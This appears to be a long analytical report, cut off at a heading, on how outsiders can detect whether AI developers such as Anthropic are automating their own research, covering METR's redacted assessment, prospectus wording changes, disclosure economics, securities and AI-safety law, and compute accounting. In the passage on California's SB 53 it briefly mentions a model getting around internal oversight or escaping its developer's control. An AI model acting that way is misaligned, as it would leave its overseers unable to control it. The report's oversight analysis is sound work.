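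Data from OpenAI give some reason to doubt that AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI researchers' use of AI had risen by about 900% since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had barely grown. The two companies' models are not far apart, so one would expect a large effect at both. But the companies may organise their research differently, and the number of experiments could also have stayed flat because researchers were short of chips rather than ideas or code.

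### What forecasters had expected

Specialists outside the company had mostly expected a smaller speed-up. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), even the most aggressive forecast the group's members had published less than three months earlier gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. Greenblatt had expected a factor between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year.

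It takes a likelihood ratio of 24 to turn odds of 4 to 96 into even odds. The public part of METR's evidence, with a slope ratio anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, is probably too weak to provide that, so these forecasters must have changed their minds largely because they trusted METR's judgement of material they had not seen.

Mowshowitz was not surprised, because the companies had been announcing the acceleration. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 for the acceleration in the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5. Outsiders had reason to discount such statements, because developers can gain from exaggerating, but they seem to have discounted these too much.

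### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR used that right, and its report includes a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and of bottlenecks that might slow the research.

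Because parts of METR's report are redacted, readers know several of its conclusions but not the reasons for them. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind that finding is redacted. METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are also redacted, according to Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report.

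The redactions also hide some evidence for innocent explanations. dprkay quotes one Anthropic researcher whose favoured interpretation was a "redacted non-AI factor". METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had multiple plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not show which explanation is right.

Anthropic said it removed confidential details because they might help rival developers speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy on scaling up models, publicly agreed with many of METR's conclusions. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. METR reported the company's reasoning without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

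### The August risk report in two versions

Anthropic had already published its own account of the acceleration. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, included an updated threshold for research automation. According to Cotra's summary of the policy, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause.

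In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, and Brinsa describes the differences. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

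The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2 and Anthropic thought the true figure was probably lower. But it gave readers a poor idea of the figure, because they could take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.2 as easily as 1.97, and they would not guess that the company thought it might already have passed the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

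Anthropic's February risk report also had a gap between its evidence and its conclusion, which was that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR found the report's evidence inadequate and agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence that was not public. An outsider would have been right to reject Anthropic's argument in February, but probably wrong to conclude that the risk was higher.

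When a developer says it has not reached a threshold, an observer should ask for the estimate and its range. If the developer gives neither, the observer cannot rule out that it is just short of the threshold.

### Trade secrecy and the closed company

The redactions could easily be ordinary trade secrecy, since the withheld material includes measurements of how Anthropic's research methods improve, which rivals would value highly. A company trying to hide research automation would hardly invite inspectors and let them publish that its pace had doubled, mostly because of AI, or let them criticise its risk report.

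Anthropic has also kept such details secret when they would have supported an innocent explanation. In April it attributed the gains in Mythos Preview that it could identify to human research. It said its most direct evidence was interviews with the people involved, but that this was also the evidence it could least substantiate publicly, because the details were sensitive. If a company withholds this kind of material whether it supports an innocent explanation or a suspicious one, outsiders can infer little from the withholding (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). Since the assessment, Anthropic has become more open on at least one point. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) noted that it published an internal model's index score in December.

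Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. OpenAI has published more detailed data on how AI performs in its own research, and Google appears to be following, so competition does not force a company to be this secretive. METR also notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives inspectors a reason to hold back.

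Trade secrecy seems the more likely explanation for Anthropic's motives, but that is little reassurance about a company that chose to reveal less. Almost all the evidence that distinguished a lasting acceleration from a one-off jump came from Anthropic's cooperation: the internal scores, the dates on which employees got each model, and the interviews. Without it, outsiders would have had to rely on Epoch's public index and on forecasts that made a large AI-driven speed-up look very unlikely. The index showed faster progress from late 2025, but that had several possible innocent explanations. To learn whether the faster pace had lasted, outsiders would have had to wait for later public models. On the slopes used above, that takes well over five months of releases, and a company could lengthen the wait by keeping its best models to itself.

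## What a company may keep secret, and when a denial breaks the law

Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to protect confidential methods, and the law encourages companies to guard such methods. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A developer that let its staff talk freely about its training methods could lose the right to sue a rival for stealing them. Any AI developer is therefore likely to keep a good deal secret, whether or not AI does its research.

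### Secrecy inside the laboratories

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so the company had its best model to itself for about seven months. Its GPT-4 technical report left out the model's size, the hardware and the training compute, citing competition and safety. Analysts published estimates that summer, but OpenAI did not confirm them.

OpenAI used code names and need-to-know teams for its next large advance, models that reason at length before answering. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a project called Q\*, and in July 2024 that the company had renamed it Strawberry. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the Strawberry "tent" before discussing it in shared offices. OpenAI released the resulting model, o1, in September 2024, ten months after the first leak. It kept the training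 method secret, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a comparable one in January 2025.

Confidentiality agreements can also hide their own existence. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and the terms forbade them to mention the promise. People who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox, and OpenAI released former employees from them within days. (US law does not let such agreements stop staff from reporting violations to regulators.)

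Secrecy can also affect a company's publications. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. Anyone counting its papers would have seen a delay or a drop that had an ordinary commercial cause.

Outsiders learned that Strawberry existed well before they learned how it worked. Similarly, a leak might reveal that a company has a system for directing research long before anyone outside can tell how much of the research the system directs.

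### Secrecy around data centres

Companies that build data centres often negotiate through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names and ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby of the University of Mary Washington found in 2025 that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centres had signed such agreements. Companies usually want secrecy to keep land prices down, to prevent rivals from learning where a company is expanding, and to delay local opposition.

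Officials in Pima County, Arizona, agreed not to name the company that would use a large proposed data centre known as Project Blue. The agreement kept the name from the public for about two years. The county supervisors approved the sale of the land in June 2025, and a month later the news site Arizona Luminaria published a 2023 county memo that named Amazon Web Services. The Tucson city council voted against annexing the site that August.

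Meta hid its name for a while by using a subsidiary, Laidley LLC, for its largest data centre, in Richland Parish, Louisiana, but it could not hide how much power the project needed. The utility Entergy had to ask state regulators for permission to build three gas-fired generating units, with a combined capacity of more than 2,200 megawatts, mainly to serve a single unnamed customer. It filed the request in autumn 2024, a few weeks before Meta confirmed that it was the customer.

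Water use can stay secret for longer because one small city may hold all the records. When The Oregonian newspaper asked how much water Google's data centres used in The Dalles, Oregon, the city sued to keep the figures secret, arguing that they were Google's trade secret. After about a year, in December 2022, the city agreed to release them. They showed that Google had used 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's total, and that its use had nearly tripled in five years.

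Some of a developer's business partners have to disclose their dealings with it. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, counted 999 filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that named Anthropic between January 1 and July 17, 2026. Anthropic, then still private, had filed none of them. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* adds that a competitor's filing for a stock-market listing disclosed the largest Anthropic contract then known. To hide its compute, a private developer therefore has to use private suppliers or sign contracts too small for the supplier to have to disclose.

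These practices are weak evidence that a developer is automating its research. Builders used shell companies and non-disclosure agreements for data centres long before AI could help with research, so a developer is about as likely to use them now whether or not it is automating its own.

### What an observer can infer from silence

Economists have a well-known argument that a company's silence should reveal what it is hiding. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyze sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it. The sellers with the best products show their proof. Buyers then think worse of those who say nothing, so the next-best sellers show theirs too, and so on. Economists call this unravelling.

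Suppose a regulator scores developers on how reassuring the facts are, from 0 if AI agents direct nearly all the research to 1 if people do all of it. At the start, the regulator considers every score equally likely. If all developers stay silent, it estimates 0.5 for each, so every developer above 0.5 gains by proving its true score. Once those developers have done so, the silent ones average 0.25, and every developer above 0.25 gains by proving its score too. This continues until only a developer at 0 has nothing to gain, so the regulator can assume the worst about any developer that stays silent.

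Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that this breaks down if a company may have nothing to report and cannot prove that it has nothing. Let n be the chance that a developer has no evidence it could show. A developer that has evidence will stay silent if its value is below a threshold t, which equals the rating that the regulator gives to silence. In the example above, this works out as:

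t = √n / (1 + √n)

If 25% of developers have nothing to report (n = 25%), the threshold t for disclosure is one third. Developers with evidence in the most alarming third of the range stay silent, and the regulator rates them 0.33 instead of the lower values they deserve. Half of the silent developers really do have nothing to report, and the regulator can't tell them from the half that are hiding evidence. Even if n is only 4%, the threshold is one sixth.

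Dye's condition probably holds for research automation. Companies have no agreed measure of it, and even with internal records, METR and Anthropic found it hard to tell whether Anthropic's pace had doubled. A developer can also raise n by deciding not to measure. If it never surveys its researchers or counts the experiments that agents choose, it can truthfully say it doesn't know.

A company that cites trade secrets has a different reason for silence. It has the facts, but publishing them would be costly. Robert Verrecchia analysed this case in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). If disclosure costs c on the same scale from 0 to 1, every developer below 2c stays silent. If c is 0.1, a silent developer's true value lies between 0 and 0.2, which is alarming. If c is 0.5 or more, every developer stays silent, and the regulator learns nothing from it. An observer therefore needs to judge how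 much disclosure would really cost.

How much a disclosure would help rivals depends on how detailed it is. A description of how agents choose experiments could help them a great deal, but a statement that research is going between 1.5 and 2 times as fast as two years ago would help very little. A developer could also let an outside reviewer see the evidence and publish only the conclusion, as Anthropic did with METR. If a company refuses even to give a rough range or allow a confidential review, trade secrecy is a weaker explanation for its silence.

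A company reveals more when it stops publishing a figure than when it never published one. OpenAI has published how many agent-workdays its research organisation uses for each human workday, and Anthropic has published the share of its code that Claude writes. If either company stopped, observers could not assume it had nothing to report, because it evidently collects the data. They should still check for an ordinary reason, such as a figure that has reached 99% and no longer changes.

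Unravelling also depends on the audience. Regulators may fear a high degree of automation while investors hope for it, so they draw opposite conclusions from the same silence. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* describes both companies trying to impress investors while reassuring governments. A private developer can do this by briefing investors under a confidentiality agreement and saying little in public. A company listed in the United States generally cannot, because the SEC's Regulation FD bars it from giving important information to selected investors without also making it public.

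### Silence, half-truths and denials in securities law

The main US rule against securities fraud is the SEC's Rule 10b-5. It forbids untrue statements of material fact and omissions of material fact that make a company's other statements misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule applies to purchases and sales of shares in private companies as well as listed ones. The SEC used it in 2018 against Theranos, a private blood-testing company that had raised more than $700 million with false claims about its technology.

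In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) the Supreme Court decided whether a company can break this part of the rule by saying nothing. Macquarie owned terminals that stored a high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 the United Nations shipping agency adopted a limit on sulphur in ships' fuel from 2020, which threatened demand for the oil. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public filings. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, and its share price fell about 41%. Moab, an investor, sued, claiming that Macquarie had to discuss the limit because SEC rules require companies to discuss known trends that may affect their results.

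The Court ruled unanimously that investors cannot sue under this part of Rule 10b-5 over a pure omission, which is silence in circumstances that give the silence no particular meaning. They can sue over a half-truth, which is a true statement that leaves out something critical. The SEC can still act against a company that ignores its disclosure rules.

Suppose a publicly traded developer's AI agents choose and run 95% of its experiments. If the developer says nothing about this, investors generally have no claim under the rule. But if it says people set the direction of all its research, investors may have a claim, because a reasonable reader would take this to mean that people choose most of the experiments. The developer could also say it uses AI widely, which is true but too vague for most investors to rely on.

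An outright denial is the most dangerous choice. Basic, the company in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger when it was. After the merger went through, shareholders who had sold at the lower price sued. The Supreme Court held that such denials can break securities law if the talks were important enough, even though the company could have refused to comment. Basic had hidden good news, so a developer that falsely denied automating its research could face the same kind of claim if the truth would have raised its share price.

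*Basic* also made a false statement more expensive for a listed company than for a private one. Courts presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects public statements, so investors don't each have to show that they read the denial. This makes it practical for thousands of them to sue together. Investors in a private company usually have to prove that they relied on what it told them.

An observer should therefore pay attention to a company's exact words. "We don't discuss our research methods" is weak evidence if the company has always given this answer. It is stronger evidence if the company used to deny automating its research, because its lawyers may have stopped approving the denial.

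### The stricter rules for a registration statement

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public has to file a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets buyers sue if the statement contains a material falsehood or leaves out a material fact that the rules require. Buyers can therefore sue over a pure omission, as the Supreme Court noted in *Macquarie*. They also don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, because it is liable even for an honest mistake.

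Banks that sell the shares are liable too unless they investigated the company's statements with reasonable care. Anthropic had 22 such banks, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged whether the document is accurate, and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

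Only people who bought the registered shares can sue under Section 11, and they have a loss to claim only if the price falls. It is therefore better at deterring a company from exaggerating its automation or hiding the risks than at making it reveal good news. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion that turns out to be wrong is not a false statement of fact, although it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for it.

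### Three versions of Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic announced on June 1, 2026, that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. It filed a public version on October 26, amended it on November 2 and 10, and listed on Nasdaq later that month. Zinner compared what the three public versions told investors about research automation.

In October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". On November 2 it added that this had already happened. It may have done so to reduce its legal risk. In a 2021 case against Google's parent company Alphabet, a federal appeals court ruled that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as merely possible when it has already come about.

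The other change concerned the threshold for AI-driven acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy, which is a doubling in the pace of progress. In October, Anthropic said it had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold. A week later, Rijo reports, it wrote that its estimates and expectations for future models indicated it "may imminently meet" the definition. On November 10 it dropped the October sentence and said it had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

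The October sentence was narrower than it may have seemed, because a statement about "current models" does not settle whether the company has met the threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, a single model can meet the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company can also meet it without such a model if it expects its pace to double. In its document on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. A day later, Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold.

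No public evidence shows that Anthropic's October wording broke any law. A company's liability under Section 11 depends on the version of the registration statement that takes effect, so it has a strong reason to correct earlier drafts. METR also published its assessment between the two amendments, which may have made "may imminently meet" look too cautious.

Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Readers who followed only the company's website could have missed it, and even readers of the prospectus had to look for it. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) indicates how much text surrounded the relevant paragraph. But the SEC's public database keeps every filed version, and the company cannot alter the old ones. Comparing successive filings line by line takes little effort and reveals changes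 that a company would rather not publicise.

The final wording is good evidence that Anthropic's management expected AI to double its pace of progress, but much weaker evidence of how far automation had gone. The company did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Investors may welcome the news, which gave the company a motive to make the determination, but it also faced a legal risk if the determination was unfounded.

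Listing made Anthropic reveal other facts that outsiders had needed to estimate. It reported quarterly revenue of $17.0 billion and put its purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure, at about $895.4 billion, a total it had left blank in October. As a listed company it will have to keep publishing accounts, but its forecasts will carry less legal risk than they did during the offering. The US safe harbour for predictions accompanied by meaningful warnings covers listed companies but not initial public offerings.

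### What AI laws require about internal use

Investors have a right to information that affects the value of their shares. Three newer sets of rules require developers to tell governments about dangers from AI, including from models they use only internally.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places the most requirements on developers that build the most capable models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and review it every year. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the framework must explain how the company assesses a model before using it extensively inside the company, and address the risk that a model might get around internal oversight. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, on a schedule that Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes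 as every three months or another reasonable interval.

California lawmakers made these summaries confidential and removed assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements, according to an analysis by the state Legislature. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the same office, and each report must state whether the incident involved internal use (Mayer Brown, 2025). In the documents they do publish, developers may redact trade secrets and information that affects cybersecurity, public safety or national security (ZwillGen).

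SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also forbids large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their own framework. According to the California State Assembly, legislators drafting the bill exempted statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

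Research automation is not itself a catastrophic risk under SB 53, which limits that term to specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A developer could therefore falsely say that people still choose all its experiments without necessarily breaking SB 53. The legal risk would be greater if the developer's own framework set a threshold for automation, because a false statement about the threshold could also be a false statement about following the framework. Companies with specific safety policies therefore face more legal risk than companies with vague ones.

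The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way. New York also requires incident reports to state whether internal use was involved. These reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and Davis Polk notes that the state's attorney general can also enforce some of the duties.

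The New York office may come to matter more than the text of the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the office's rulemaking powers as broad, so the office might be able to ask more specific questions about internal use without waiting for a new law. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* gives the penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and says private parties cannot sue under the act.

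The European Union asks about research automation more directly. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta has refused. The code's safety chapter lists the ability to automate AI research among the possible sources of systemic risk. Under the chapter, developers should also describe, in a confidential report to the Commission's AI Office, how they have used a model and expect to use it, including in developing other models.

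Developers generally owe this report when they put a model on the European market, so they may not owe one for a model they use only for their own research and never sell. The penalties are much larger than the American ones. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving incorrect or misleading answers to its requests for information. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion.

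All three sets of rules give officials more information than they give the public. They may still help an outside observer, because a company that must regularly assess its internal use can no longer plausibly say that it has nothing to report (in Dye's terms, the duty to assess lowers n). The observer can then ask whether the company has filed an assessment and whether it covers research automation. A refusal to answer those narrow questions is more informative than a general refusal to discuss research methods.

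### Consumer protection and the 2026 subpoenas

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, whether or not the companies are publicly traded. It has to show that a statement, or an omission that made a statement misleading, was likely to mislead reasonable people about something that mattered to their choices. In a 1984 case about International Harvester tractors, the FTC decided that simply saying nothing about a subject is generally not deceptive, although it can be unfair if it causes serious harm. Customers probably care more about whether a model is safe than about whether people or AI designed it, so a false statement about research automation alone would make a weak consumer case.

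In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The subpoenas reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

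A company can challenge an agency's subpoena or ask the agency to keep its documents confidential, but it cannot simply ignore the subpoena. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about a material fact is a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison in most cases. Documents about safety incidents could reveal which models and agents a company uses internally, and what work the agents do. The public would probably not see these documents unless the case led to a complaint or a trial, which could take years.

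If the FTC finds deception, it usually starts by ordering the company to stop. The company generally faces fines, of somewhat more than $50,000 per violation, only if it breaks that order. The threat is therefore mild for a first false statement but much more serious for a company already under an order, because the FTC may count each misled customer as a separate violation.

### The legal cost of each kind of statement

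Section 11 is usually the most expensive of these laws for a listed company. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion. Buyers cannot recover more than the offering price, so that sum is roughly the most they could in theory claim over the prospectus, though settlements tend to be a small fraction of the maximum. The table assumes a US developer large enough for SB 53 to apply in full.

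| What the company says about research automation | Cost for a private company | Cost for a listed company |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: "We don't comment on our research." | Usually none. It still owes officials confidential reports on catastrophic risk and has to answer subpoenas. | Usually none under Rule 10b-5. The SEC can act if its rules required the fact, and buyers can sue if the company left such a fact out of a registration statement. |
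| A vague true statement: "We use AI throughout our work." | Almost none | Almost none, unless it presents a risk as merely possible when it has already come about |
| A half-truth: "People set the direction of all our research", when agents choose nearly every experiment | Claims from investors who relied on it, and SEC action. Up to $1 million under SB 53 if it concerns catastrophic risk or the company's own framework. | The same, plus lawsuits by shareholders as a group. In a registration statement, buyers need not prove intent. |
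| A false statement: "AI does not choose our experiments." | The same as for a half-truth, but easier to prove. Possible criminal charges if the company used it to raise money or told it to a federal agency. A lie to the press alone may break no law. | The same as for a half-truth, but easier to prove. A lie to the press can be enough for a shareholder lawsuit if it affected the share price, and a deliberate one can lead to criminal charges. |

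## How to test the explanation that computing capacity is short

A developer that tightens usage limits, slows its service or delays a product can say that it lacks chips, usually at little legal risk. Moving chips from customers to AI research agents would have the same effects. A chip shortage weakens these effects as evidence of automated research only to the extent that it makes them more common without such automation. An observer therefore needs to know how severe the shortage was at the time and how the company divided the chips it had.

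### Evidence that chips were short in 2026

Demand for the output of AI models has probably been growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of a given size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while its indicators of demand grow about tenfold. If both rates held for a year, demand would nearly triple relative to supply. Epoch AI warns that its indicators are imperfect, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how much of the growth comes from small, cheap models. But figures from a single company suggest a similar pace. Ojha's *The Compute Crunch* reports that businesses connecting their software to OpenAI's models went from about 6 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a minute to 15 billion in roughly five months, which is about ninefold a year.

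Chipmakers could not expand fast enough to meet demand. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, said in January that it would spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that customers were still asking for more.

Anthropic's customers noticed the strain when the company cut quotas at peak hours and encouraged people to use its models at other times. Alderson's *Is the AI compute crunch here?* reproduces a status page showing that Anthropic's chat site was available 98.92% of the time over 30 days, or nearly eight hours of disruption. Software faults also cause outages, so this figure is weaker evidence of a chip shortage than the quota cuts are.

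Google's treatment of Meta is better evidence. In June the Financial Times reported that Google had limited Meta's use of its Gemini models because it could not supply all the capacity Meta wanted. Constantin (2026), in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*, adds that Google also restricted several other clients and was renting compute from SpaceX. A company that turns away business from a large client gives up revenue and may lose the client, and Meta was already moving work to its own model. Google declined to comment, so it was not using the shortage as a public excuse.

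Rents for chips had risen too. The Chinese news item *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, from 钛媒体, summarises a November note to clients from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. The figures imply that an H200, an Nvidia chip on the market since 2024, was renting for about $6.50 an hour that week. Specialist cloud firms had commonly advertised it for under $4 in 2025, and rents normally fall as a chip ages.

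By then, though, the market was loosening. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply" in recent weeks. SpaceX cut the rent on small clusters of Blackwell chips, a newer Nvidia generation, from about $15 an hour per chip to $10 to $12. Faisal (2026), in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, cites reports that some long leases had become 30 to 40% cheaper within a few weeks and that spending on AI had stalled.

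The shortage had not simply ended. SpaceX's price cut only lowered small customers' prices to roughly what large ones already paid, and Faisal notes that several published rental price indices held fairly steady. But a developer that blamed scarce chips in June had a better case than one that did so in December. An observer should check the excuse against the market in the month the company offers it.

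### A real shortage can result from a choice

Whether customers run short depends heavily on how many chips developers give them. Epoch AI calculated what Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could produce if every one of them ran the same large open model. For requests of medium length the answer was 6 billion tokens of output a second. Epoch AI put potential demand at between 200 million and 4 billion, so on these figures there was enough for everyone. If two-thirds of the chips were busy with training and research, however, the rest would produce only 2 billion, and customers could easily run short. (For very long requests, which coding agents often make, the total was just 500 million, so there could be a shortage even if every chip served customers.)

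Anthropic divides its compute in about this way, according to its prospectus. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. Anthropic cut its peak-hour quotas in the same half-year. It may well have had no spare chips in those hours, but it would have had some if it had done less research.

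That does not show that AI was doing the research. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024 and about $2 billion on serving. Agents were then too weak to contribute much, so a research share of two-thirds or more is about as likely whether or not AI is doing the research (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Leading developers spend this way because a better model wins future customers. Some of the chips would also be hard to lend to serving for a few busy hours, since a large training run can occupy a whole cluster for weeks.

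An increase in the share of computing capacity used for research would be more informative than a high share. A developer that raised its share from 70% to 85% while telling customers that chips were scarce would need to explain what the additional research was. The explanation could still be innocent, such as a single very large training run.

### What outsiders can calculate

All of a developer's compute has to go somewhere, which gives a simple accounting identity:

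total compute = serving + safeguards + training and research + idle

Safeguards are programs that check customers' requests for misuse. Idle compute includes spare machines, broken ones and new racks not yet switched on. Outsiders can estimate total compute from chip purchases, power supply and spending, and the compute used for serving from revenue, prices and traffic. Subtracting serving from the total leaves the residual compute, which contains everything else.

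The difficulty is that the errors in both estimates carry over into the residual. Take an illustrative developer with 2.0 million H100-equivalents, of which 0.5 million serve customers. Suppose an outsider knows the total to within 20% and serving to within 50%. The total then lies between 1.6 and 2.4 million, and serving between 0.25 and 0.75 million:

Lowest residual: 1.6 − 0.75 = 0.85 million

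Highest residual: 2.4 − 0.25 = 2.15 million

Now suppose the developer moves 0.2 million H100-equivalents from customers to research. The true residual rises from 1.5 to 1.7 million. Both figures are well inside the outsider's range, so the outsider cannot detect the move from this calculation, even though customers have lost 40% of their capacity. Even if the two errors are independent, the range narrows only to about 1.0 to 2.0 million. To be certain of detecting the move, the outsider would need to know the total to within about 3% and serving capacity to within about 8%.

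Comparing the same company at two dates helps somewhat, because an error that affects both estimates equally cancels out. But a fast-growing company can favour research without taking chips from customers. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is increasing fourfold a year, or about 41% a quarter. If the illustrative fleet grew at that rate, it would gain 0.83 million H100-equivalents in three months. If demand grew tenfold a year, it would rise by 78% over the same period, and customers would need about 0.39 million of the new chips to keep the same service. If they got only 0.2 million, they would face tighter limits despite having more chips, and the company could truthfully say that demand had outgrown supply.

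More efficient software can also hide a transfer of computing capacity from customers to research. If the work the developer's software gets from each chip doubles every six months, roughly the pace Forethought estimated for language models, then after four and a half months 0.3 million H100-equivalents can do what 0.5 million did before. If demand stayed steady, the company could move the other 0.2 million to research without customers noticing.

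Shifts in computing use are easier to detect from shares than from totals. In the illustration, the transfer reduces serving from 25% of the fleet to 15%, and an observer who knew those percentages could see the change without knowing the size of the fleet. Anthropic's prospectus gave this kind of information, and its later accounts will show large shifts if they divide the computing bill in the same way. A share of spending only approximates a share of chips, because the company may use its older, cheaper chips to serve customers. The company also has to decide how to divide the cost of machines that do both kinds of work.

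### Overestimates of training compute

An outsider who wants to isolate the compute used for research might also subtract the training runs behind released models, which requires estimating how much compute those runs used. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the training compute of Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations.

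Outsiders who overestimate the compute used for training will underestimate what is left for everything else. As a rough calculation, if an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated peak, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy a fleet of 2.0 million H100-equivalents for about a day and a half. Even ten such runs would take only about two weeks of the fleet's year. Most of the residual would therefore have to come from other uses, such as experiments, abandoned runs, the production of training data, or research agents. Each of these can use a lot of compute even when humans direct the work.

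Kaplan's statement is limited evidence. It concerns training compute and does not show that outsiders overestimate Anthropic's total compute. Only Anthropic has the records to check it, and low training costs make a newly listed company look efficient. Still, observers should treat training runs as a weak explanation for a large residual unless the developer gives figures for them.

### When new capacity opens

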